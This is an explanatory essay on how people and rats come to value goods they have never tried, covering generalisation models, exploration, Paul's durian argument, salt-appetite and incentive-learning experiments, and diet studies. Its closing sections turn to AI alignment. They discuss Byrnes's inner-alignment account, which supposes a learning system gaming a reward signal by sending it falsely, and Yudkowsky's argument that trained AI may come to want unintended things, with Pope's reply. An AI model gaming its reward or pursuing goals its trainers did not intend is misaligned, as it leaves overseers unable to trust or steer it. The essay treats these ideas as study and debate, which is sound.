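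Customers generalised from restaurants they knew to similar ones they hadn't tried, which directed them towards more promising choices. They also adjusted how much they explored to the average quality of restaurants in their city. This fits Gershman and Niv's idea that beliefs about a class of options set the starting value for a new option in that class.

The approach builds on a theory of generalisation that Schulz (2019) developed in a doctoral thesis. According to this theory, people generalise mainly by learning a function, meaning a rule that takes the features of an option as input and gives its value as output. Schulz models this with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts the value of a new option from the values of similar ones. With only one past meal to go on, the prediction is simple. Let m be the value the diner expects from restaurants in general, y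 the value of the meal she had, s the similarity between that restaurant and the new one, from 0 to 1, and n the amount of random variation between meals. If restaurants vary around m with a variance of 1, then

estimate = m + [s / (1 + n)] × (y − m)

uncertainty = √(1 − s² / (1 + n))

For example, suppose m is 0, n is 0.25 and the diner has had one Thai meal, which was worth 1 to her. A second Thai restaurant has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, so she learns quite a lot about it from that meal, and she estimates its value at 0.64 with an uncertainty of 0.70. A pizzeria has a similarity of only 0.2, so she learns almost nothing about it and estimates its value at 0.16 with an uncertainty of 0.98.

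Schulz and colleagues found that customers seek out uncertain options as well as ones they expect to like, which makes sense because a person learns more from trying uncertain options. Models commonly represent this by adding a bonus to each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. If the bonus is half the uncertainty, the second Thai restaurant still scores higher than the pizzeria, by 0.99 to 0.65. If it is twice the uncertainty, the pizzeria scores higher, by 2.13 to 2.04, although the diner still expects the pizza to be worse.

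Restaurants that customers were trying for the first time also turned out worse on average than those they returned to. This doesn't show that customers forecast poorly, because even a perfect forecaster would get the same result. Suppose a customer would give 3 stars to half the restaurants of a certain type and 5 stars to the other half, but can't tell which are which until she tries them. She correctly expects 4 stars on average from a new one. If she returns only to the 5-star ones, her first orders will average 4 stars and her repeat orders 5.

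### Why choices are a poor guide to forecasts

People's choices could be a misleading guide to what they expect to enjoy, as with the diner who chooses the pizzeria out of curiosity. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles and recorded how satisfied they were after each choice. The styles were all familiar to some participants and all unfamiliar to others. The researchers estimated how satisfied each person would have expected to be with each style, given her experience so far and allowing for people getting tired of hearing the same thing. Participants with unfamiliar styles chose a style other than the one with the highest estimated expectation 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.7 per cent for those with familiar styles.

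These people weren't necessarily bad at predicting what they would like. In the best-fitting model, their exploration was random and declined over time, and people more open to experience explored more. Someone who wants to find out what she thinks of an unfamiliar style has to listen to it, even if she expects to prefer another.

Novelty can also attract people when there is nothing to gain from it. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, found that people favoured less familiar options even though familiarity was unrelated to the outcome. They suggest that the brain uses novelty as a rough measure of uncertainty. So a person who orders the tea jelly may not expect to enjoy it much, or may have no expectation at all.

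People sometimes prefer what they know. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), participants usually chose to learn about the options they were least sure of, but when overall uncertainty was especially high, they returned to the ones they knew more about. Similarly, a shopper in a foreign supermarket full of strange labels may pick the one brand she recognises, but this wouldn't show that she expects to dislike the others.

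Uncertainty may also affect how good people expect a food to taste. When participants in *Joint effect of uncertainty-of-outcome and calorie content on food preference* (2026) chose between low-calorie foods, they expected an uncertain option to be tastier than a certain one. If people expect a flavour to taste better because it is unknown, they are neither extending a value from similar foods nor learning from experience with this one.

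### A program that predicts taste in art

Researchers can avoid the problem of curiosity by asking people directly how much they like something. A team at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) did this with paintings, and built a program that describes each painting by simple features, such as its colours, and more complex ones, such as how abstract it is. The program gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, as in the feature formula. It could predict how much a person would like a painting from her ratings of other paintings, and also from other people's ratings.

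According to another Caltech article, the same program, without further training, accurately predicted which photographs volunteers would like, even though its weights came from a different kind of picture. The team also found that a neural network trained only to recognise objects had developed features that predict people's taste in art. Learning to see may therefore give a person many of the features she needs to judge paintings before she takes any interest in art.

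The program did less well with how one person's taste differs from another's. In Caltech's *Computers predict people's tastes in art*, the neuroscientist John O'Doherty suggests that these differences could depend on what a painting means to someone, past experiences and other personal traits. For example, a woman may love a dull picture of a harbour because she grew up there.

Features that predict how much people like one kind of good may not predict how much they like another. In *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences*, participants judged faces, snacks and fractals, which are computer-generated patterns. Hue, the position of a colour on the spectrum, affected how much they liked the fractals but not the faces or snacks. More saturated colour made faces more attractive but had no such effect on fractals or snacks. Someone who learned from faces how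 much weight to give saturation, and then applied that weight to snacks, would make worse predictions than someone who ignored saturation.

Even the art program doesn't quite show that people can value a good before trying it. The program made its forecast from features alone, but the volunteers rated each painting while looking at it, which is how one tries a painting. Their ratings are more like the ice cream eater's verdict on her first spoonful than her guess beforehand. The program does show that liking depends on features regularly enough to be forecast.

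### Paul's argument about durian

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences such a forecast isn't possible for the person herself. One of the examples in Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is durian, a tropical fruit with a powerful smell that some people love and others find revolting. Suppose a woman who has never had durian can have either durian or pineapple for breakfast. The argument goes roughly as follows:

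1. To choose rationally between them, she has to compare how valuable each experience would be to her.
2. The value of tasting durian depends on what it is like for her to taste it.
3. She can't know what it is like until she has tasted it.
4. So she can't give the experience a value beforehand, and she can't choose rationally by comparing the two values.

Paul's own solution is that someone who has never tasted durian can choose it to find out what it is like. That discovery can be worth having whether or not the person enjoys the fruit. Paul is more concerned with larger decisions, such as whether to have a child, where curiosity may seem a strange reason for choosing.

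The argument applies best to goods that people value for the experience itself, when that experience is unlike any they have had. Paul accepts that people can know some things, such as a shark attack, would be terrible without having been through them. De Font-Reaulx's scorpion is a similar case. Tea jelly doesn't pose much of a problem for Paul either, since the participants knew what both tea and jelly were like.

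Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it will be like, so they would reject the step from the third claim to the fourth. To make such an estimate, the woman could, for example, ask people who usually share her tastes or consider how she reacted to other strong-smelling foods.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, she learns that 7 in 10 people with tastes like hers love durian, which would make it worth 3 to her, and the rest hate it, which would make it worth −4. The expected value of her first taste is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9. If pineapple is worth 1, she should narrowly prefer pineapple for a single breakfast. But suppose she is staying for ten days. If she eats pineapple every day, she gets 10. If she tries durian on the first day, she can keep eating it if she loves it, for a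 total of 30, or switch to pineapple if she hates it, for a total of −4 + 9 = 5. The expected total is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5, which includes the value of finding out whether she likes durian, so she should try it.

The reply seems right about rational choice, but it doesn't make her forecast accurate. She expects 0.9 from her first taste and will get either 3 or −4. Paul objects to relying on testimony partly because she can't tell from other people's reports of their reactions which group she belongs to. Testimony is a much better guide to goods that nearly everyone reacts to in the same way.

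In *What Imagination Teaches* (2020), Amy Kind challenges the third claim instead, arguing that people can sometimes learn what a new experience is like by adding to or modifying past experiences in imagination. The food imaging study provides some support for this, since its participants seem to have imagined tea jelly by combining memories of tea and jelly. But they already knew both ingredients. It is harder to see which memories someone could combine to imagine the burn of chilli if she has never felt anything like it, and she would have no way of checking whether she had imagined it correctly. Kind's reply is most convincing when the new experience is similar to old ones, which is where Paul's argument is already weakest.

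### How far to trust other people's ratings

Most people now get testimony about unfamiliar goods from online ratings. Meister and Reinholtz, in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, point out that people usually rate a product on its own, but shoppers use the ratings to compare products. Someone might give a cheap motel five stars for being clean and a grand hotel four stars for slow room service. A traveller who therefore expected to enjoy the motel more would probably be disappointed.

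Ratings can also change the experience they are supposed to predict. According to the IESE business school article *Cheap and cheerful?* (2025), people's enjoyment of a restaurant, film or weekend away depends partly on what they expected, and experiences with lower ratings often come as a pleasant surprise. If so, a glowing review may make a meal less enjoyable by raising the diner's hopes. Even a friend's honest report on the same food could mislead the diner if the friend had expected nothing special.

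### Which goods people can forecast

These studies don't tell us how accurate people's own forecasts are, because they didn't ask people to predict how much they would enjoy an untried good and then compare each prediction with the result. But the feature formula helps to identify where a forecast is likely to go wrong. Let φ̂ be the features a person believes a good has and φ the features it actually has. Let w be her current weights, w* the weights that would best fit the rewards she gets from such goods, and ε whatever the features leave out. Then

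r − V(x) = w·(φ − φ̂) + (w* − w)·φ + ε

The left side is the prediction error at the first taste. The first term on the right is the error from being wrong about the good, such as not realising how sweet the ice cream is. A label or an honest friend can largely remove it. The second term is the error from having the wrong weights, as when the woman gave no weight to coldness. More experience of similar goods tends to reduce it, and testimony may help if it comes from people who react as she does. The last term includes combinations she hasn't thought of and personal associations, like the harbour in the painting.

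People should therefore forecast best when a good is a mild variation on things they know well, such as a new brand of vanilla ice cream. Tea jelly is harder, because even someone who knows tea and jelly has to guess how they go together. The relation between features and reward may then be more complicated than a weighted sum. In experiments by Schulz, Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis, some participants could still learn when features were related to reward non-linearly. Others went back to learning about each option as if it had no features, which is closer to the updating model, even though features would have helped them.

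Durian and chilli are harder still, because a newcomer has no weight for the new quality and can only rely on her experience of strange foods in general or on what other people tell her. If she relies on other people, the size of her error depends largely on how much their reactions differ. The average reaction will probably be close to her own for a new fruit that almost everyone finds pleasant, but it could be far off in either direction for durian.

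The evidence so far counts strongly against the pure updating model for goods made from familiar parts, but much less so for goods with a really new quality. People may choose sensibly among those without much idea of how much they will value the experience.

### Accurate forecasts and learned weights

Even if people could forecast the value of every new good perfectly, this wouldn't show that their weights were innate or had never changed. The art program, for example, started with no taste in art. It generalised well to pictures it had no ratings for because it had learned its weights from volunteers' ratings of other pictures.

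The same could be true of a person. Suppose one woman was born with weights of 0.6 for sweetness and 0.5 for fat, while another started with weights of 0 and learned from experience. If the second woman has had 20 sweet foods and 20 fatty ones, tasting each quality separately and updating with a learning rate of 0.2, her weights have reached about 99 per cent of the first woman's. Before tasting ice cream, the first woman values it at 1.10 and the second at 1.09. An ordinary taste test would not tell them apart, even though the first has always followed the generalising model and the second has been updating her weights since childhood.

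To find out whether weights are learned, researchers need to know how forecasts for an untried good depend on experience with other goods. Gershman and Niv's experiments with imaginary crops tested this for very recent experience. The participants who imagined tea jelly had had tea and jelly just beforehand, and probably many times earlier in their lives. The tea jelly study shows that they used old memories to value a new food, but it doesn't show how much of their liking for tea came from drinking it.

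*Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences* links measurable properties of pictures, such as their colours, both to what infants prefer to look at and to which art adults prefer. Since infants have no experience of art galleries, some of the weights adults give these properties may be present very early in life. But those weights could still be learned rather than innate, because infants have already spent months looking at faces, toys and rooms, often while someone was feeding or comforting them. They may also look at a picture for a long time because it is easy to see or surprising, without liking it in the way an adult likes a painting.

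## Whether a change in value requires direct experience

A woman who loves ice cream may turn it down after a large dinner and want it again the next afternoon. Psychologists call this revaluation, a change in how much someone wants a good, caused by a new bodily state or new information. The generalising model allows for it easily, because she can work out what ice cream is worth to her now. The updating model has more trouble, because if she reuses a stored value that she learned in the past, that value should not change until she eats ice cream on a full stomach and enjoys it less.

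Her behaviour is consistent with both models, because she has been full and hungry thousands of times and could have stored one value for ice cream when hungry and another when full. To distinguish the models, researchers needed animals that had never tasted a particular food in a particular bodily state. Two lines of research on rats met this condition, but their results seem to conflict.

### The salt lever

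Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound for eight seconds, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall appeared before squirts of sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats could neither trigger nor prevent the squirts. Over at least 50 pairings, they learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

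The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers showed the rats the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the third. Most also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws at the sight of the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes good.

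Later that day the squirts of salt water resumed, and the rats now liked the taste, but tasting it made them no keener on the lever. A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever lost most of its appeal, even though they had enjoyed the salt water the last time they tasted it. Both changes in the lever's appeal happened before the rats had tasted the salt water with their sodium at its new level.

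The simple update rule can't produce this immediate change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a squirt gives a reward of −3 normally and +3 to a rat short of salt. With a learning rate of 0.2, the lever's stored value after 50 squirts is almost exactly −3, and the injection doesn't change it. The value rises only as the rat tastes salt in its new state, to −1.8 after one squirt, −0.84 after two, −0.07 after three and 0.54 after four. A rat that relied on this value would avoid the lever four times and approach it on the fifth. Learning weights for features doesn't solve the problem, because the rats had learned a negative weight for saltiness and had never had a chance to learn another for saltiness when short of salt.

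### Rats that went on pressing

Bernard Balleine, a psychologist then at Cambridge, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then let some of them eat their fill before a test. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about the pellets. Full rats that had only ever eaten the pellets when hungry pressed as much as hungry rats did, while full rats that had eaten some pellets when full before the test pressed less. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the experiment.

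Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to eat or drink something to find out what it is worth in a given bodily state. Lopez and colleagues tested the idea on thirst, with 32 rats and two flavoured drinks. Each rat first had three half-hour sessions with one of the drinks, either while thirsty or after drinking freely. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the test, half of each group got as much water as they wanted. The table gives their presses in the test, first with the lever disconnected and then with the drink available again, as a percentage of their presses in the last training session.

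| State when they first tried the drink | State at the test | Presses without the drink | Presses with the drink back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% | 71% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% | 77% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% | 96% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% | 85% |

Only the rats in the first row pressed reliably less than the others when the lever was disconnected (p < .05). They were no less thirsty than the rats in the second row but, unlike them, had already tried the drink in that state. With eight rats per group, the figures are noisy, and the differences among the other three groups could easily be due to chance. Once the drink came back, the rats in the second row also pressed less, as expected if they were finding out that they no longer wanted it much.

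What the rats learned about one drink didn't carry over to another. In a further experiment, 36 rats pulled a chain for one drink and pressed a lever for the other. Each rat had tried one of the drinks when thirsty and the other when not. When tested without thirst, the rats performed the action that had earned the drink they had tried without thirst less often than the other action. They seem to have kept a separate value for each drink, which fits the updating endpoint, and perhaps for each drink in each bodily state.

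The result also holds in the other direction. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained rats that weren't thirsty and then made some of them thirsty. Only rats that had already tried the drink when thirsty pressed more for it. A more recent review, *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, reports the same pattern for many other changes in hunger and thirst.

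These rats must have combined the knowledge that the lever brings the drink with a stored value for the drink. Their pressing depended on what they had learned about the drink elsewhere, which would not have changed a stored value for pressing the lever. Only very long training seems to attach value to the pressing itself. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, the effect of eating the pellets on a full stomach depended on how much the rats had practised, and other research suggests that heavily practised rats go on pressing even after learning that they no longer want what the lever brings.

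### Cues, actions and the flap on the food tray

The salt rats may have changed at once, unlike these rats, because a lack of salt can kill. Another possible explanation is that the salt lever was only a signal, whereas the other rats had to act. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, favour the second explanation. They argue that a signal for food or drink can motivate an animal according to its present bodily state, even if the animal has no experience of the food or drink in that state. The value an animal puts on the result of its own action does depend on such experience, they argue.

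But an accidental finding from Balleine's original study suggests that how soon the food follows the action also matters. After pressing the lever, the rats had to push open a flap to reach their pellets. Rats that had trained hungry, and had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach, kept pressing the lever when full but mostly didn't push the flap to get the food, perhaps because the flap smelled of pellets. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) reports that the researchers later studied this more carefully and confirmed that experience matters less for results that follow an action almost immediately than for later ones.

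Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. The illness had already given him an aversion to watermelon, but the thought of it still appealed to him until he got near it.

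An animal that lacks something may become more eager to act without working out which action would help. In a 1983 study that Byrnes describes, Dickinson and Nicholas put rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door. The researchers then made the rats short of salt and sealed both doors. The lack of salt made the rats press the lever more, and they pressed it just as much if it had brought them plain water as if it had brought them salt water.

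The same could be true of the rats that gnawed the salt lever, since gnawing it had never produced salt. Their behaviour is good evidence that the lever had become attractive to them, but poor evidence that they were planning to get salt.

### How a brain could re-score a taste

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt result by distinguishing two kinds of memory. A rat could remember only that the lever was bad, which is a stored value, or it could remember that the lever comes before intense saltiness, which is a fact. With the fact, it can work out a new value whenever its body changes. In its simplest form, this comes to

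V(lever) = P(salt given lever) × R(salt, bodily state)

where P is the probability the rat has learned and R is the reward function. In the invented example P is 1, so the lever's value is −3 in a rat with enough sodium and +3 in one without. Dayan and Berridge point out that a rat can't find the second figure in its memory, because all its memories of very salty water are nasty ones. Something has to supply a value the rat has never experienced.

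An inborn reward function could do that if it took the state of the body into account. One way to write such a function is

reward = distance from bodily balance before − distance after

Suppose the reward from a squirt of salt solution is how much closer it brings a rat to its ideal sodium level. If the ideal is 100 and each squirt adds 10, a rat already at 100 gets a reward of −10 because it ends up 10 away from the ideal. A rat at 80 gets +10 because it ends up 10 away instead of 20. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies a model of this kind to salt appetite. The recordings from dopamine neurons in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* also fit the model. The neurons' activity fell below its usual level when rats with enough sodium tasted salt, but when salt-deprived rats tasted it, activity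 rose even more than it had for sugar.

Those recordings show what happens when salt is on the tongue. It is harder to explain how the brain gets the right answer from a lever. Robinson and Berridge use an earlier model in which

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of what the cue predicts, κ represents the brain's current state, and the last term is the discounted value of whatever comes afterwards. κ is 1 in the state in which the rat learned, so log κ is 0 and the old value applies. If r is −3 and κ rises to about 148, log κ is 5 and the lever's value becomes +2, leaving aside anything that follows the salt. The third lever, which predicted nothing, did not become attractive, as it should have if the same κ applied to every cue. So κ must depend on what a cue predicts, and the rat must have remembered the saltiness as well as how bad it was.

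Steven Byrnes proposed a more specific mechanism in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). Byrnes was struck that an AI system that learns about its reward function only from past rewards couldn't have done what the rats did. As in shard theory, one part of the brain learns about the world, and an older, inborn part issues rewards. The older part has no information about levers, but whenever the rat tastes salt, the signal from its taste buds trains a predictor to recognize the patterns of activity in the first part that tend to come just before salt. When the lever appears, those patterns recur and the predictor signals that salt is coming. An inborn rule then issues a reward if the body is short of salt.

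Byrnes also considered two other ways the older part could get this information. In one, it reads the predictions that the cortex is already making about its next inputs, though Byrnes knew of little independent evidence for such a connection. In the other, it rewards the cortex for sending a signal whenever the rat tastes salt. But the cortex might learn to send the signal whenever the rat lacked salt, because this would earn rewards too.

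Byrnes has since marked the post as out of date, and the 2024 article replaces it. The article drops the idea that the rats were carrying out a plan but keeps the central claim that the rat's prediction of salt is the same before and after the injection, and only the inborn response to it changes. Byrnes adds that specific bodily predictions, such as "salt is coming", fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the general sense that a plan is good can extend across many steps. This would explain why a full rat presses the lever but doesn't open the flap.

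The two accounts differ over how freely the brain can use its reward function. If rats could imagine any outcome and judge how rewarding it would be in their present state, Balleine's full rats should have imagined the pellets and stopped pressing. They kept pressing, which favours the limited access Byrnes describes. Byrnes also doubts that a brain could run its real reward function on imagined events, because that function depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several other brain regions. Dayan and Berridge can reply that animals evaluate their own actions with a different kind of model, in which the value of an outcome comes from memories of having tasted it. On either account, the rats in the salt experiment had to learn that the lever meant salt, but didn't need to learn that salt would be good.

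### Was the value really new?

The rats may instead have learned the response from milder experiences. They had never been severely short of salt, but they may have been slightly short of it now and then, and their ordinary feed may have tasted slightly salty. If so, they could have learned that salty food is better at such times and applied this to a much stronger taste and a much greater need. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than the inborn response but worth checking.

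Shipley and Colwill repeated the incentive learning experiment with weaker sugar water and found that rats adjusted at once to being thirsty, without having tried the drink in that state. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted the sugar water. They suggested that it tasted much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. An animal can therefore give a new drink the value it already gives a familiar one. The strong sugar water apparently didn't resemble plain water enough for this to happen.

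This is an unusually clear case of generalisation, from research that people often cite for the opposite view. An animal's need for direct experience seems to depend on how similar the new case is to one it has already learned about, and on whether the animal has an inborn circuit for it.

Even if the response to salt was inborn, the experiment doesn't show that the reward function changed, because bodily state was already one of its inputs. The injection changed that input, which changed the lever's value without giving the rats any new information about the lever. Other things that had been paired with salt also changed in value. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats that lacked salt drank bitter or sour solutions that had once contained it but no longer did. The change affected these things only through what the rats had learned about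 salt, so the sugar lever and the third lever were unaffected.

This counts against the claim that wanting can change only after a new reward. It doesn't show that animals can change their wanting this way for goods in general, because natural selection had prepared rats for a shortage of salt. People can likewise revalue ice cream when their hunger changes because it contains sugar and fat, but an inborn circuit would help them much less in coming to like chess.

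The pressing experiments show a change in the value function that required experience. The rats' reward function presumably already treated food as less rewarding on a full stomach, but their estimate of how rewarding the pellets would be didn't change until they ate some while full. One could also call what they learned information, a fact about how pellets taste to a full rat. But no description of the pellets would have given it to them, and it changed what they would work for. People have an advantage because someone can tell them that soup is wonderful after a cold walk, but their estimates can lag too. Byrnes's children get grumpy when they miss a meal, and are astonished at the first bite to discover how much they wanted to eat.

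### Eight weeks of rich snacks

In the animal experiments, the reward function could have stayed fixed. A study of people suggests that diet might change it. Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing*, randomly assigned people of normal weight to a daily snack that was either high in fat and sugar or low in both. Participants ate the snack for eight weeks on top of their usual diet.

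The rich snack reduced people's preference for low-fat food and increased their brains' response to food. It also strengthened their brains' response while they learned which signals went together, a task that involved neither food nor reward. Changes in body weight and metabolism did not account for these effects. The comparison group also had a daily snack, so the habit of snacking can't explain them either.

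New information is an unlikely explanation, since it doesn't take eight weeks to learn what a snack tastes like. A change in the value function is a better candidate, since a snack that kept turning out better than expected would raise the weight people put on fat. But these adults had eaten fat and sugar all their lives. The weights they put on both should have settled long before, so one more rich food should have produced only small prediction errors and small corrections.

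It seems more likely that the snack changed how people's brains respond to food, so that low-fat food gave them less reward than before, or rich food more. The results of the learning task also support this, because a higher weight on fat wouldn't affect how someone learns about signals unrelated to eating. Perhaps the snack raised something like the learning rate. If either is right, the usual assumption that the reward function is largely innate is too simple, and a person's diet can change the standard by which she judges later meals.

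A rival explanation is contrast. Someone who eats a rich dessert every day may find a low-fat one thin by comparison, but this might stop a few weeks after they give up the rich one. Testing people again some months later would help distinguish a temporary contrast from a lasting change. Either way, the effect spread beyond the snack to other food, unlike incentive learning in rats, which was limited to the particular drink they had tried.

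### Calories nobody could taste

A person trying a new food usually learns several things at once: how it tastes, what is in it and how she feels afterwards. De Araujo, Lin, Veldhuizen and colleagues (2013) isolated the last of these in *Metabolic Regulation of Brain Response to Food Cues*. Participants consumed flavoured drinks over several days. One flavour always came with 112.5 calories of maltodextrin, a starchy powder, in an amount they couldn't detect, and another came with no calories. The researchers then scanned participants' brains while they drank both flavours without calories.

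Participants had come to like the flavour previously paired with calories slightly more. They didn't know that the drink had contained calories and couldn't have told from the taste, so they couldn't have reasoned their way to liking the flavour more. The body seems to have registered a reward some time after the drink, and the flavour that came before it gained value, as in the updating model.

But activity in the nucleus accumbens, where dopamine is thought to influence wanting, tracked how much the drink had raised people's blood sugar when it still contained calories, not how much more they liked the flavour. Everyone had drunk the same amount, so the differences in blood sugar came from how their bodies handled it. The change in liking went with activity in the insula, a region that processes taste. One experience may therefore have taught the brain both how pleasant the flavour was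 and how much energy it brought.

If the calories are the reward and the flavour only predicts them, the value function changed. But if the pleasure of the flavour is itself a reward, the reward from the same sip changed too, and the two functions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The participants didn't come to like both flavours equally, so the credit must have gone to a feature specific to one flavour and not to "flavoured drink" in general. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would also have liked a sweet or an ice cream with that flavour.

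### Shoppers who stick with their favourites

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own experiences, which makes it much harder to tell whether experience has changed what they value. Riefer, Prior, Blair and colleagues (2017), in *Coherency-maximizing exploration in the supermarket*, used several years of purchase records from more than 280,000 supermarket customers for six kinds of product. They examined when a shopper who had been buying the same thing would try an alternative.

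The longer shoppers had been buying a product, the less likely they were to switch. They were also more interested in coupons for rival products when they had only recently settled on a favourite. Standard models of exploration predict that people will become more likely to switch over time, because the longer someone buys one coffee, the less she knows about the others, which may have improved or become cheaper since she last tried them.

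Riefer and colleagues suggest that people's preferences follow their choices. A shopper who keeps buying one coffee comes to value it more, which keeps her preferences consistent with what she does. This would be a change in her value function, even though the coffee tastes the same as ever. The update rule doesn't predict this change, because once her estimate matches how good the coffee is, no prediction error remains to raise it further.

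However, the same pattern could appear even if nobody's values changed after the first cup. Suppose a shopper has a 10 per cent chance of switching on each trip if she likes a brand and a 50 per cent chance if she doesn't much like it, and suppose she likes half the brands she tries. Her chance of switching is 30 per cent on average when she has just started on a brand. If she is still buying it three trips later, she probably likes it, and the chance has fallen to 16 per cent. Long runs of purchases therefore tend to be of brands that people liked from the start. The coupon evidence also fits this explanation, because someone who has just changed brands is less likely to have found one she likes.

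We can learn even less from the results about whether a change in value spreads. Shoppers who explored a lot in one product category tended to do so in the others, and Riefer, in *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017), says that people seem to have "exploration personalities". But this stable difference between people doesn't mean that growing attached to a coffee makes anyone more attached to a brand of bread.

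To find out whether buying something makes people value it, researchers would have to randomly assign each shopper a coffee for a few months and then let her choose. The large experiment that effectively randomised people's first choices between lotteries found no such effect, but a lottery ticket gives a person little to get used to. Coffee would be a better test because drinking it regularly could change her tastes even if choosing it did not.

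## What humans' liking for ice cream shows

Natural selection had prepared rats for a shortage of salt, which may be why they could revalue the salt lever at once, but it couldn't have prepared humans for ice cream. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has used ice cream since 2007 as an example of a gap between what shaped a mind and what it ends up wanting. Others think the example shows only that people learn to like what rewards them.

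### The argument from taste buds

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to circuits that reinforce behaviour. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them were more likely to get the calories they needed. Calories are now cheap, but taste buds still work the same way. According to Yudkowsky, a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything people's ancestors ate, so it appeals to those circuits more than the foods that shaped them did. Someone trying to have as many descendants as possible would not eat it unless they were starving.

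*Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2007, explains why people want things other than descendants. Animals learned from reward long before any of them could reason about the coming winter. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already rewarded them. Evolution would have had to replace this whole system to produce people who cared only about their descendants.

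In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine aliens who have studied how humans evolved. The aliens could work out that humans would crave fat, sugar and salt, and might then predict that humans would love raw bear fat with honey and flakes of salt. They would have no particular reason to predict ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers who know exactly how they trained an AI system still won't know what it will want once it has many more options.

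*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, explains why people can't taste how nutritious a food is. It was far easier for evolution to find genes that connected the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than genes that gave people a concept of health and made them want to be healthy. Taste therefore stood in for nutrition, which worked as long as people had only the foods their ancestors had. Soares likewise said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the difference between tasty food and healthy food was small at first but became large once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos.

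### More sugar and fat than ice cream

A reader pointed out a mistake in the early version of the argument. Anyone with honey and gazelle fat could have made something richer than ice cream. Ice cream is about 20 per cent sugar and 10 per cent fat. Honey is 82 per cent sugar, and rendered animal fat is all fat, so a mixture of equal parts is 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat. A mixture of three parts honey to seven parts fat also has slightly more salt than ice cream.

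Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought the example had become more meaningful, though harder to explain. If people simply wanted as much sugar, fat and salt as possible, they would prefer the honey and fat to ice cream. They also like ice cream better cold than melted, for instance, which has no obvious connection to what their ancestors needed from food.

The same reader pointed out that melted ice cream and warm cola both taste too sweet, and suggested that people may have an inborn defence against very sweet food. Cold would avoid triggering it by dulling the sweetness, while the sugar still reached the blood. This is speculation, though the experiment with undetectable calories found that a drink's effect on blood sugar can change how the brain responds to its flavour. If the explanation is right, the woman who gave cold more weight after her first bowl made a mistake, since she enjoys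 cold only because it lets her enjoy more sugar than she otherwise could.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, one of the two originators of shard theory, replied to a podcast version of the argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope accepts that ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, and that natural selection therefore favoured reward circuits that respond to these substances. When a modern person eats ice cream, these circuits produce reward, which makes her more inclined to eat it again and to go where she can get it. We call this inclination a food preference. Companies profit from strong preferences, so they develop foods, such as ice cream, that produce a lot of reward.

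On this account, the woman's learning worked normally. She ate ice cream, received a reward and came to want more, as the update rule predicts. Machine learning researchers say that a system misgeneralises if it does well on its training examples but applies the wrong lesson to new cases. Pope denies that the woman did this, because ice cream was one of her training examples. Anyone who saw her eat it and knew she had received a reward could have predicted that she would want it again.

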